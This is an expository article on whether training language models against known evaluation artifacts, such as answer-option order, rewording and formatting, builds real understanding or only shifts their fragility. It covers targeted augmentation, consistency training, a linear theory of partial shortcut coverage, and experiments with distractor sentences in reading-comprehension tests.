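# Does training away known evaluation artifacts improve understanding or hide fragility?

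## What evaluation artifacts are and how they are trained away

An evaluation artifact is a feature of a test's presentation, such as the order of the answer options or the layout of the text, that affects a score but should not. Most work on the problem concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers compare these models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, many of which are multiple choice. If a model picks the right option partly because of its position in the list, the score reflects both knowledge of the subject and a habit of favoring that position. A developer who finds such a habit can train it out, but it is harder to tell what else the training changes. The model may now respond to the meaning of questions more generally, or it may have lost only the habit the developer measured.

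Here is one question from CSQA, a benchmark of everyday common sense, in four versions.

| Version | Question | Options, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Where would I not want a fox? | hen house, English hunt, mountains, outside bedroom window, England |
| Options reordered | Where would I not want a fox? | mountains, English hunt, England, outside bedroom window, hen house |
| Reworded | In which of these places would a fox be unwelcome? | as in the original |
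| Reformatted | QUESTION: Where would I not want a fox? | as in the original, but with numbers on separate lines instead of letters |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave the original and reordered versions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 correctly chose "hen house" for the original. After three other options traded places, it chose "outside bedroom window", which had not moved. The reworded and reformatted versions are invented examples of the two other artifacts that researchers measure most often.

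Each altered version is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to an input, made to see whether the output changes. All three are *meaning-preserving*, since the right answer is still the hen house. Deleting the word "not" from the question would be a *meaning-changing* perturbation, because the hen house would no longer be the right answer. A *perturbation family* is a group of perturbations made by one kind of rule, such as all 120 orderings of five options or all paraphrases. A model that gives the same answer before and after a meaning-preserving perturbation shows *invariance* to it. A model that fails to change its answer when the right answer has changed shows *overstability*.

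Whether a perturbation preserves meaning depends on the task, and it is easy to change the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the expected answer stay the same and that the text keep all the information needed to reach it. In the samples checked, 99.8% of perturbed questions kept that information. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synonym substitution with a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, in which the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of the theory, so a good psychology student might hesitate over the substitute, and a model's wrong answer would not clearly be the model's fault.

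### Early measurements

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, described the order problem in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 put the highest probability on the letter A, which stood for pizza. When pizza and French beans swapped places, A still had the highest probability. To compare models, the researchers presented each question with its options in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and computed the share of orderings in which the model picked its most frequent choice. With four options, chance is about 25%. GPT-2 scored close to that, while Codex and the larger InstructGPT, which OpenAI had both trained further from GPT-3, scored far higher. The measure doesn't depend on whether the choice is right, so a model that picks the same wrong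 option in all 24 orderings scores 100%.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used a harsher measure. They used the correct answers to find the option orderings that most helped and most hurt each model, then took the difference between the two accuracies. For GPT-4 on a set of logical deduction problems, accuracy ranged from about 84% to 97%, a gap of 13 points. For Llama-2-13b, a small open model from Meta, accuracy on abstract algebra ranged from 0% to 85%. A model that always answered A would have a gap of 100 points, so the gap measures how much damage reordering can do at worst and is weak evidence of what an ordinary shuffle would do.

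They proposed that reordering changes an answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and position then determines which one it picks. In support, they found that the gap was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors. If that is right, training can make a model less sensitive to order by making it more confident in its answers, without teaching it anything about order.

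Formatting can matter as much. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reported differences of up to 76 accuracy points for Llama-2-13b between prompt formats with the same meaning. Newer models are still sensitive to presentation. In tests that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues found average performance drops of up to about 21%, and a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

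### Adding perturbed copies

The simpler of the two basic remedies is based on the idea of a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose option C is right in 40% of the training questions. A model can then lower its training error a little by favouring C, and it will still favour C on a test where C is right no more often than any other option.

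*Targeted augmentation* removes the reward for favouring an answer position. The developer copies a training question with the options in random order, updates the correct letter to match, and trains as usual. If the right answer, "hen house", moves from A to E, the correct letter becomes E. Position then no longer predicts the answer, so preferring C doesn't help. The word "targeted" distinguishes this method from distorting everything at random. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), which deals with data collected under varying conditions, the augmentation randomises only features whose link to the answer is accidental and preserves those that carry real information.

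The *coverage* of an augmentation is the set of shortcuts it randomises so that they no longer predict the answer in training. Shuffling the answer options covers position but not length, so if the correct options in the training data also tend to be the longest, length still predicts the answer after shuffling. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, observes that coverage is always partial in practice, because real data contain several shortcuts and any set of edits randomises only some of them.

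*Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) measures how the order of options affects Laya, a model of 421 million parameters that scores a given list of options instead of writing text. Khan and L showed Laya 951 questions, each with its options in several orders, and its answer changed at least once on 25.8% of them. Training it on 2,818 further examples with shuffled options reduced that figure to 7.2%, while training a separate copy on the same examples without shuffling reduced it to 11.4%. Most of the 18.6-point improvement therefore came with the extra training (14.4 points), and only 4.2 points came from the shuffling.

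Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture fits this well. The extra examples raised Laya's accuracy from 69% to about 86%. Before training, its answers had changed on 54% of the questions where it was least confident, compared with 8% where it was most confident. This evidence is limited because it comes from one small model of an unusual type, and another language model wrote the questions and the answer key. However, the comparison between the two training runs counts changed answers, so it doesn't depend on the answer key being right.

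Developers of large models now routinely vary how they present training tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a group of open-source language models, describes combining reasoning tasks with 30 system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a user's request) and three answer formats. For tasks in which the model calls outside software, the developers also randomised tool names, parameter order, instruction layout and how the model submits its final answer.

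### Penalising disagreement

*Consistency training* acts on the disagreement directly. It penalises a model for answering differently on versions of the same input. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general form of the penalty, or loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

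Here $x$ is an input, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two perturbations of it. The function $f_\theta$ gives the quantity being compared, usually the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the possible answers, and $d$ is a distance between its values under the two perturbations. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and pairs of perturbations. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this average.

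In an invented example, a model gives "hen house" a probability of 0.7, "mountains" 0.2 and "England" 0.1. After the options are reordered, it gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A common measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two. It is zero when the sets are identical and at most about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). For these numbers it is about 0.054. With more than two versions of a question, one can average the distance over all pairs, as in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which adds the result to the ordinary training loss on correct answers.

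Some variants compare the network's internal activity instead of its answers. Others take the model's answer to a clean prompt and train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding the model for making the same choice under every ordering.

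The general loss does not use correct answers, so the method can run on unlabelled questions. Its weakness is that a model incurs no penalty for wrongly answering "mountains" to all four versions of the fox question. As Africa and Mani point out, consistent answers can still be incorrect. Adding the ordinary loss on labelled answers helps where labels exist, but consistency training, like augmentation, still requires someone to choose the perturbations beforehand.

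### A definition of understanding that can be tested

A model's answers can stop depending on option order without the model understanding the questions any better, as another of Khan and L's results shows. They also trained Laya with a different input layout, in which all options share the same position codes and cannot influence one another inside the encoder, the part of the network that reads the text. The share of questions whose answer changed with option order dropped to 0.5%. Accuracy was 86.0%, against 86.3% for the model trained on shuffled options. The layout hides most of the information about order from the network, which is sensible engineering but has no bearing on whether the network understands the questions.

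Under a more demanding definition, a model understands a class of questions to the extent that its answers stay the same when a question is changed without altering its meaning, change to match the right answer when the meaning changes, and do both for kinds of changes the model never trained on.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, formalise something close to the first two parts. They require prompts with the same intent to produce the same distribution of responses, and prompts with different intents to produce different ones. They note that one good answer is ambiguous evidence, since the model may have recognised familiar wording. Their criterion deliberately leaves out truth, so a model trained only on economic data from 2020 could pass while giving the same outdated answer to every phrasing of a question about 2023. That is too lenient for benchmark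 questions, which have right answers. When a change to the question changes the right answer, the model should switch to the new correct option, not just to a different one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a kit for testing both sides. It includes invariance tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and directional tests, where it should change in a known way. It also includes pairs of questions that differ in one decisive word, such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm. A version of BERT, an early language model from Google, detected duplicate questions with 91% accuracy on the standard benchmark but failed on 98% of the before-and-after pairs.

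A standing philosophical objection to any definition of this sort is that behaviour cannot establish understanding. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in their internal processing so that only one of them is intelligent. His best-known illustration is a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table. John Searle makes a related point with his Chinese room, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. He imagines himself following a program to answer messages in Chinese, convincing the people outside that he understands the language when he understands none of it. If either argument succeeds, even a perfect score on every possible perturbation would not establish whether a system understands.

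More modestly, the definition can show that a model lacks a particular ability. Whatever goes on inside GPT-4, its answer to the fox question depended on something other than the question's meaning. The definition can also separate the two accounts of what training does. There is reason to expect improvement on kinds of change that training did not include if training produced a more general response to meaning, but not if it removed one habit. Block's lookup machine passes any such test only because its table has an entry for every possible input, and a few thousand shuffled questions do not provide such a table.

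Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of models' internal workings already count against the view that a model is a giant lookup table. They also find that shallow heuristics persist alongside more general mechanisms in the same model. In their view, a correct answer may come from either, and the useful question is which one the model uses on a given task.

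### What can happen to the rest

Suppose training on shuffled answer options raises a model's accuracy on questions with reordered options from 60% to 80%. The gain shows *near transfer* if it extends to new examples of a perturbation family the model trained on, such as orderings that never appeared in training. It shows *far transfer* if it extends to families the model did not train on, such as rewording or reformatting the questions.

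When the training yields only near transfer, the model's fragility to each of the other families may be unchanged, so that it is exactly as sensitive to formatting as before. Or training may have made the fragility worse, for instance because the model relies more on layout now that position is no longer useful. People should not confuse these cases, as they do now, because fragility that already existed is a reason to train on more families, while fragility that the training created is a reason to doubt the training.

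We cannot tell them apart by testing only the trained model. In each of the invented cases below, the trained model scores 62% on reformatted questions, so we need the score before training to see what happened.

| Reformatted questions, before | Reformatted questions, after | Outcome | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | far transfer | 12 / 20 = 0.6 |
| 62% | 62% | fragility left where it was | 0 / 20 = 0 |
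| 70% | 62% | fragility made worse | −8 / 20 = −0.4 |

Ideally there is also a control like Khan and L's, a copy of the model trained on the same examples without the perturbations. Without this control, a general rise in accuracy can be mistaken for far transfer. Outsiders testing a released model seldom have either comparison, because the developer has usually already mixed the varied prompts into training.

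Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can both hide damage. Researchers often group test inputs by which shortcuts mislead the model. For example, the groups might be inputs where only position misleads it, only option length does, both do, or neither does. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst. Alavi proves, for a simple linear model, that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy on some other group, so a developer who tracked only the worst group would miss the loss.

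The last column of the table is the *transfer ratio*, the gain on untrained perturbations divided by the gain on trained ones, both in points of test score. A ratio near 1 means the benefit carried over almost in full, and a negative ratio means the untrained perturbations now do more harm than before. The ratio is unreliable when the gain on trained perturbations is small. If that gain is two points, one point of noise in the gain on untrained perturbations shifts the ratio by 0.5.

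A worse defect of the transfer ratio is that it doesn't measure how a model handles changes to an input's meaning. If training has taught a model to ignore small words, most paraphrases and layout changes won't alter its answers, and its transfer ratio may be excellent. But the model will still answer "hen house" when asked where one *would* want a fox.

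## Theory: what happens when training covers only some of the shortcuts

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, described how training an image classifier against one shortcut amplifies its reliance on another. They named the pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next. They tested it on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures and, independently, so does the object beside the car (a fire hydrant for a sedan, say, or a cow for a truck).

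Li and colleagues noted that worst-group accuracy is a poor guide here because it mainly reflects performance on pictures where both cues mislead. They also measured how far accuracy drops when only the background misleads and when only the object does. Alavi later reran the benchmark and found that, under ordinary training, accuracy dropped 8.3 points for the background and 10.1 for the object. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to the pictures a first model got wrong, cut the background drop to 1.2 points but increased the object drop to 16.4. The two Just Train Twice figures varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so their exact size is uncertain.

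Evidence from natural photographs is more mixed. Li and colleagues found that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average across the models they tested. One network had been trained on pictures with scrambled textures, a targeted augmentation against reliance on texture. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for an ordinary network, which suggests that it linked the watermark to cartons more strongly. But the watermark lowered its accuracy over all classes by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7.

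### The additive rule

Alavi set out to explain when covering one shortcut makes another do more damage. The model is a linear classifier that chooses between two answers. Each input has one *core* feature, the content that should decide the answer, and several shortcuts. Every feature points to the right answer with some fixed probability in the training data, and the features' errors are independent. Covering a shortcut means setting it at random in every training example, so it points to the right answer half the time.

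The *salience* of a feature that is right with probability $u$ is its log-odds:

$$\lambda(u) = \log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of zero, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.944. By Bayes's rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds of an answer, so their log-odds add. Logistic regression, the standard way of fitting such a classifier, learns exactly these saliences as its weights if it has enough data. Each feature then adds its salience to the total for the answer it supports, and the classifier picks the answer with the larger total.

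Now sort the inputs into groups according to which shortcuts mislead, keeping only inputs where the core points to the right answer. The margin of a group is

$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{uncovered, helping}} s_j \; - \sum_{\text{uncovered, misleading}} s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the salience of shortcut $j$. The classifier gets the group right exactly when $M$ is positive. Covered shortcuts have no salience and drop out of the sum.

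In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong answer, so the group's margin is the salience of the core feature minus the combined salience of those shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut means its salience is no longer subtracted, so the worst margin always rises and worst-group accuracy never falls. But a group that the shortcut was helping loses that same amount from its margin, and it goes from right to wrong if its margin was positive but no larger than that amount.

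This makes the word "amplifies" in Li and colleagues' account slightly misleading, at least for the logistic case. The weights on the uncovered shortcuts don't change, but those shortcuts do more harm because a cue that happened to outweigh them is gone.

### A worked example

This example uses invented questions with two options each. The core is knowledge of the subject, which points to the right option 80% of the time (salience 1.386). The two shortcuts are option position, which points to it 75% of the time (1.099), and a cue in the wording, which does so 85% of the time (1.735). The table gives each group's margin for every choice of which shortcuts training covers.

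| Group | Nothing covered | Position covered | Wording covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 4.22 | 3.12 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Only position misleads | 2.02 | 3.12 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Only wording misleads | 0.75 | −0.35 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Both mislead | −1.45 | −0.35 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Suppose a developer covers position by shuffling the options. Before the shuffling, the classifier was right where only wording misleads, with a margin of 1.386 + 1.099 − 1.735 = 0.75. Without the help of position, the margin there falls to −0.35 and the classifier is wrong. The worst margin improves from −1.45 to −0.35, as the theorem requires, but it is still negative. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at zero and does not reflect the rise in failing groups from one to two.

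Before training, no feature outweighed the other two combined, so the classifier went with the majority. After training, the covered model gives weight only to the core and the wording, and more to the wording, so it always gives the answer that the wording favors. It would pass any test of option order perfectly without using its knowledge of the subject.

Covering both shortcuts makes the classifier correct on every group but lowers its accuracy on questions like those in the original training data. That accuracy starts at about 90%, because three imperfect cues together predict the answer better than any one of them. Covering position lowers it to 85%, and covering both shortcuts lowers it to 80%, the reliability of the core alone. Successful training would therefore cause some loss of ordinary benchmark accuracy when the core is imperfect.

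### When partial coverage is enough

The model is correct on all groups if and only if the core's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts. In the example, covering wording alone would have been enough, since the core's salience (1.386) exceeds that of the remaining shortcut (1.099). The developer mistakenly started with the weaker shortcut. A developer can cover the fewest shortcuts by working in decreasing order of salience until the combined salience of the rest is less than the core's.

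This is more hopeful than the trade-off theorem for adversarial perturbations of images, under which resisting one kind of distortion can rule out resisting another. In Alavi's model, a developer can fix every group, but doing so requires a list of the shortcuts. A developer who covers option position because it is easy to shuffle, and doesn't know about the wording cue, can't tell that the stronger shortcut is still there.

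### Augmented examples with the wrong label

An edit meant to preserve meaning sometimes changes it. If a paraphrasing tool drops the "not" from the question about where one would not want a fox, and the training example keeps the label "hen house", the example teaches the model to disregard the content. When a share $\delta$ of the edited examples have this fault, the core's reliability in training falls from $p$ to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. Every group remains correct as long as $\delta$ stays below

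$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where $R$ is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. In the worked example with only wording covered, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.75 and the tolerance is 0.05/0.6, or about 8%. At that rate the core is right in only 75% of the training examples, no better than option position. With both shortcuts covered the tolerance is 50%. Incomplete coverage therefore also makes training more sensitive to bad edits.

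The problem is worse if the core and the uncovered shortcuts always predict the correct label in the original training data. Suppose an edited example's content now supports answer B, but its label and all the uncovered shortcuts still point to A. Apart from the covered features, it looks exactly like a genuine B question on which every uncovered shortcut points to A. A classifier that ignores the covered features must give both inputs the same answer, so if it fits the faulty example, it gets the genuine question wrong.

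In Alavi's simulation, one such faulty example among 1,000 drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance for faulty examples. A single genuine example in which a shortcut not yet covered by training points to the wrong answer would also restore some.

Networks that classify bird photographs showed the same dependence on coverage. Each photograph had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. When training covered only the background, mislabelling 5% of the edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When it covered both, the same mislabelling reduced accuracy only from 98.2% to 96.8%. The formula had predicted that the networks would tolerate 10% and 50% mislabelling, which was far too high. Alavi then corrected for the fact that only 21% of the birds were waterbirds, which lowered the predictions to 3% and 21%,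 close to where the networks failed. Because the correction was made after the original predictions failed, it needs to be tested on new data.

Consistency training, which penalizes differences between the model's outputs for the original and the edited picture, made the damage worse. At an error rate of 10% with both shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. The penalty pushes the model to treat the two pictures alike, but some of the pairs showed different kinds of bird.

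Error rates of this size are realistic for automatic editing. When Alavi had an image generator edit whole pictures of birds and cars and another model check the results, between 38% and 81% of the accepted edits had altered the bird or car itself. Protecting the object with a mask reduced that to almost zero. Text has no equivalent mask, because a paraphrase often has to change the words that carry the meaning.

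### What a certificate can cover

Alavi also derives a certificate, an upper bound on a trained model's error that applies to any architecture. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, it is

$$\text{error on edited inputs} \;\le\; \text{error on ordinary inputs} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\bar\delta_t}$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the share of accepted edits of kind $t$ that change the model's prediction, and $\bar\delta_t$ is an audit's upper bound on the share of those edits that changed the right answer. For the bird classifiers with both shortcuts covered, the bound was about 8% to 9%, and the measured error was under 2%.

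Every term in the bound comes from edits that somebody thought to make, so the bound doesn't cover other shortcuts. More data of the same kind couldn't fill this gap. Suppose two features both predict the answer in training. The first could be the core feature and the second a shortcut, or the reverse, and the training data would be identical. On inputs where the features disagree, any classifier that is right in one case is wrong in the other. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge from outside the data about which changes preserve meaning.

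The certificate doesn't cover combinations of edits either. In one simulation, adding up the separate effects of two edits predicted an error of 52%, but applying both produced an error of 100%. A model can therefore pass separate tests of reordering and rewording and still fail on questions that are both reordered and reworded. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that evaluations of these methods mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and don't establish whether it uses relevant features instead.

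### Tests on networks

Deep networks are not linear, so Alavi trained one to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The images had four artificial shortcuts added: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the correct label 95% of the time. With ordinary training, the network reached 99.2% accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was zero because it had learned nothing usable about cats and dogs.

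Alavi then trained networks with each of the 16 possible combinations of the four shortcuts covered. Average worst-group accuracy stayed below 7% with up to three shortcuts covered and reached 70.9% with all four. In the groups where the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the right answer and another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the changes large enough to distinguish from noise, 97.6% went in the predicted direction.

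One prediction failed. Further coverage should not have affected groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, but those groups lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came when training covered the last shortcut. The animals are hard to tell apart at this size, and shortcuts had been helping the network correctly classify pictures it would otherwise have got wrong.

The next experiment bears most directly on far transfer. Alavi added four shortcuts to the original four, but training covered only the original ones. In groups where only the uncovered four could mislead, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got worse and none improved. Accuracy on the covered shortcuts had little room to rise and went from 98% to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, so a standard benchmark would have shown almost none of this loss.

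Alavi concludes that this rules out transfer to uncovered families. That is right for these networks, but the experiment's design made transfer unlikely. A corner patch and a small checkerboard have nothing in common that a network could learn to ignore, whereas rewording a question and reformatting it both preserve its meaning.

The same experiment exposed a weakness in the usual way of measuring sensitivity, which is to count changed predictions. With eight redundant shortcuts, changing one almost never changed the network's prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a search that measured how far the log-odds moved found all eight in every run. Most tests of language models count changed answers, as Khan and L did with Laya, so a low count may only mean that several shortcuts support the same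 answer.

The losses were much smaller with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds that matched the kind of bird 95% of the time, and added a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. The network had already trained on ImageNet.

| Shortcuts covered | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
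| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark was misleading, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points where only the background was misleading. Both losses are real but small compared with the gains where both cues were misleading. The theory predicted the direction of these changes but not their size. Under the rule with the measured saliences, every group should have stayed correct throughout, so the losses must come from individual photographs in which the bird was hard to recognise.

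All these results come from runs in which every training input was edited. Developers more often add edited copies to the originals, which reduces both the losses and the protection. If half the training questions in the worked example had shuffled options, position would still be right 62.5% of the time. Its salience would be 0.511, and the group where only wording misleads would stay correct with a margin of 0.16. In Alavi's simulations, editing half the inputs produced only 35% of the predicted losses. It also protected less on the cats and dogs, where worst-group accuracy with every shortcut covered was 40.3%, compared with 70.9% when all inputs were edited. On the birds, the difference was small.

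The evidence from text is weaker and points partly the other way. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. HANS is a test set for this task in which shared words are a misleading cue. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge", though they share the same words. Alavi started from a BERT model that scored 59.0% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and trained it further on 12 kinds of rewriting, including changes of names, style, length and formatting. Its score rose to 64.7%. Very few of the rewritten pairs resembled the misleading ones in HANS, so the gain looks like modest far transfer.

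Extra training may account for some of the gain, because a shorter run on the same rewrites reached only 59.4% and Alavi reports no equally long run on unedited sentences. The model was also still wrong on about two thirds of the pairs where one sentence did not follow from the other. A method that used prior knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut scored 69.8%.

Another method added kinds of rewriting one at a time. After the first, which made the second sentence longer, the HANS score dropped from 59.0% to 56.6%. It then rose to 62.3% as the method added more. Choosing the kinds carefully worked no better than using all 12 equally.

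### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption these experiments test least is that shortcuts are independent, because Alavi built the artificial shortcuts to be independent, as Li and colleagues did for UrbanCars. Real cues often occur together. Suppose the right option tends to be both the longest and the most carefully qualified, that the two cues always agree in training, and that their combined salience is 1.735. Training that starts from equal weights will split this between them, about 0.87 each. If the developer then covers length, the qualifying words actually gain weight, taking on the whole 1.735. With a core of 1.386, a group in which only those words mislead goes from right to wrong. The additive rule, applied to the two original weights, predicts that it stays right. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, reports signs that strong and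 weak shortcuts interact and describes the effect as unknown.

Linearity held surprisingly well for the cat and dog images. The sum of the shortcuts' separately measured effects explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy when several misled at once. But a patch, a border and a tint barely interfere with one another in an image. There is less reason to expect effects to add up when one edit rewrites a sentence and another changes its layout.

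The theory assumes that features are fixed, and of its assumptions this one matters most for whether training improves understanding. In the linear model the core has a set reliability, and no amount of coverage can make it more informative, so the theory cannot show a model learning to read questions better. Networks, however, can learn new features. When Alavi pasted a bird of the other kind into a photograph and left the background and watermark unchanged, the ordinary network's answer matched the pasted bird in 58.8% of cases. The figure was 90.0% when training had covered the background and 97.0% when it had covered both shortcuts. Covering only the background had made the network rely much more on the bird, although it also did worse than the ordinary network when only the watermark was misleading.

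The cat-and-dog experiment shows how much this depends on what the network has already learned. That network was trained from scratch, and with three of the four shortcuts covered, it classified images by the animal in at most 22% of comparable tests. Retraining only its last layer to remove shortcuts didn't help much either, but the same procedure recovered most of the benefit on the pretrained bird network. Language models are presumably closer to the bird network, because they are pretrained on a great deal of text before they are trained on shuffled options.

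Finally, Alavi chose strong shortcuts, adjusting the patterns and the watermark until ordinary networks clearly used them. Shortcuts in a real benchmark may be much weaker. A cue that is right 55% of the time has a salience of 0.2, so if the core is right 95% of the time, it would take 15 such cues misleading together to outweigh it. On questions that a model finds easy, covering a few of these weak cues in training should do no harm. The risk is concentrated in questions where the model is close to guessing, which is also where Pezeshkpour and Hruschka expected option order to matter.

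## Text experiments that changed the training examples and then the test

The cleanest tests of transfer in text date from 2017 to 2021. Researchers changed one thing in a small reading model's training examples, retrained the model, and then changed one or two things in the test. These models are now obsolete, but their failures are much easier to explain than those of a chatbot whose developer keeps the training data private.

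In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of each Wikipedia paragraph in SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question by copying a few words from the paragraph. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", they added "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The right answer is still Prague, but a model that looks for the sentence most like the question will pick Chicago. The average F1, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across sixteen published models. People lost only 3.4 points when they read paragraphs with a randomly chosen distractor.

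A program wrote the distractor sentences by swapping names, numbers, nouns and adjectives in the question for related ones and inserting a fake answer from a fixed list, which had one entry for each type of answer. Jia and Liang then added such sentences to the training paragraphs and retrained a model called BiDAF on the original and altered paragraphs together. Its F1 rose from 34.8 to 70.4 on paragraphs with distractors and barely changed on ordinary paragraphs (75.8 to 75.1).

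The next test changed the attack in two ways that make no difference to a human reader. It moved the distractor to the front of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, with Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean as the fake person. On this version, retraining raised F1 only from 34.3 to 39.2, which gives a transfer ratio of 4.9/35.6, or 0.14.

### Cues that the augmentation introduced

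Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, attributed the failure to two cues that were in Jia and Liang's training data but not in the original SQuAD. The last sentence of an altered paragraph never contained the answer, and the few names on the list of fake answers were almost never right. A model could learn to skip the last sentence and avoid those names without reading the distractor any more carefully. The additive rule in the previous section assumes a fixed list of shortcuts, but here the augmentation added new ones.

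To remove both cues, Wang and Bansal inserted the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew the fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the same type. They used a stronger model than BiDAF, and distractors made up 20% of its augmented training data. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary paragraphs | Distractor at end | Distractor at random place | Distractor at front | Distractor at front, new fake answers |
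|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 84.65 | 42.45 | 40.48 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| Distractors at end, fixed fake answers | 83.76 | 79.55 | 59.03 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| Distractors anywhere, varied fake answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 76.02 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The narrow training in the second row has a transfer ratio of 0.13 on the modified attack in the last column, almost the same as Jia and Liang found with a weaker model. Diverse training scored 30 points higher on that attack. Varying the position mattered far more than varying the fake answers. When Wang and Bansal varied the position but kept the fixed list of fake answers, the model already reached 73.65.

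Diverse training had put distractors at the front of some paragraphs and used thousands of fake answers, so it already covered the kind of modified attack tested in the bottom row. That result therefore doesn't show far transfer.

A smaller experiment is better evidence that the model learned something about the distractors. Wang and Bansal trained one copy of the model with distractors only in the middle of the paragraph. It scored 74.74 when the distractor was at the end and 74.33 when it was at the front, both about 32 points above the model trained without distractors. A copy trained with distractors only at the front scored 79.81 when the distractor was at the front and 60.22 when it was at the end. The copy trained on middle distractors couldn't avoid them during training by skipping the first or last sentence, so it had to rely more on what the sentences said.

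Even so, the distractors in all of these tests came from the same procedure. Wang and Bansal hoped that their method would extend to other attacks that insert text, but they didn't try any, and they didn't test rewording or changes in layout.

Marcus (2024), in *Power in Numbers*, repeated the narrow training with ELECTRA-Small, a newer pretrained model, and used GPT-3.5 to write the distractors. Training with one distractor at the end raised F1 on that attack from 29.3 to 84.2. But with one distractor at the front, the trained model scored 24.1, lower than the model trained without distractors, so the transfer ratio was negative. With two distractors at the end, the trained model scored only 34.4.

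Marcus also trained models with four or five distractors at the end of each paragraph. These models scored above 70 on nearly every test, including paragraphs with several distractors at the front, but below 40 with a single distractor at the front. Marcus was unsure why. The models may have learned to reject sentences that resemble the question only when they come last or in a group, which would explain why a lone distractor at the front still fooled them. Marcus reports no repeat runs, so small differences between these scores mean little, but a gap of more than 30 points is unlikely to be noise.

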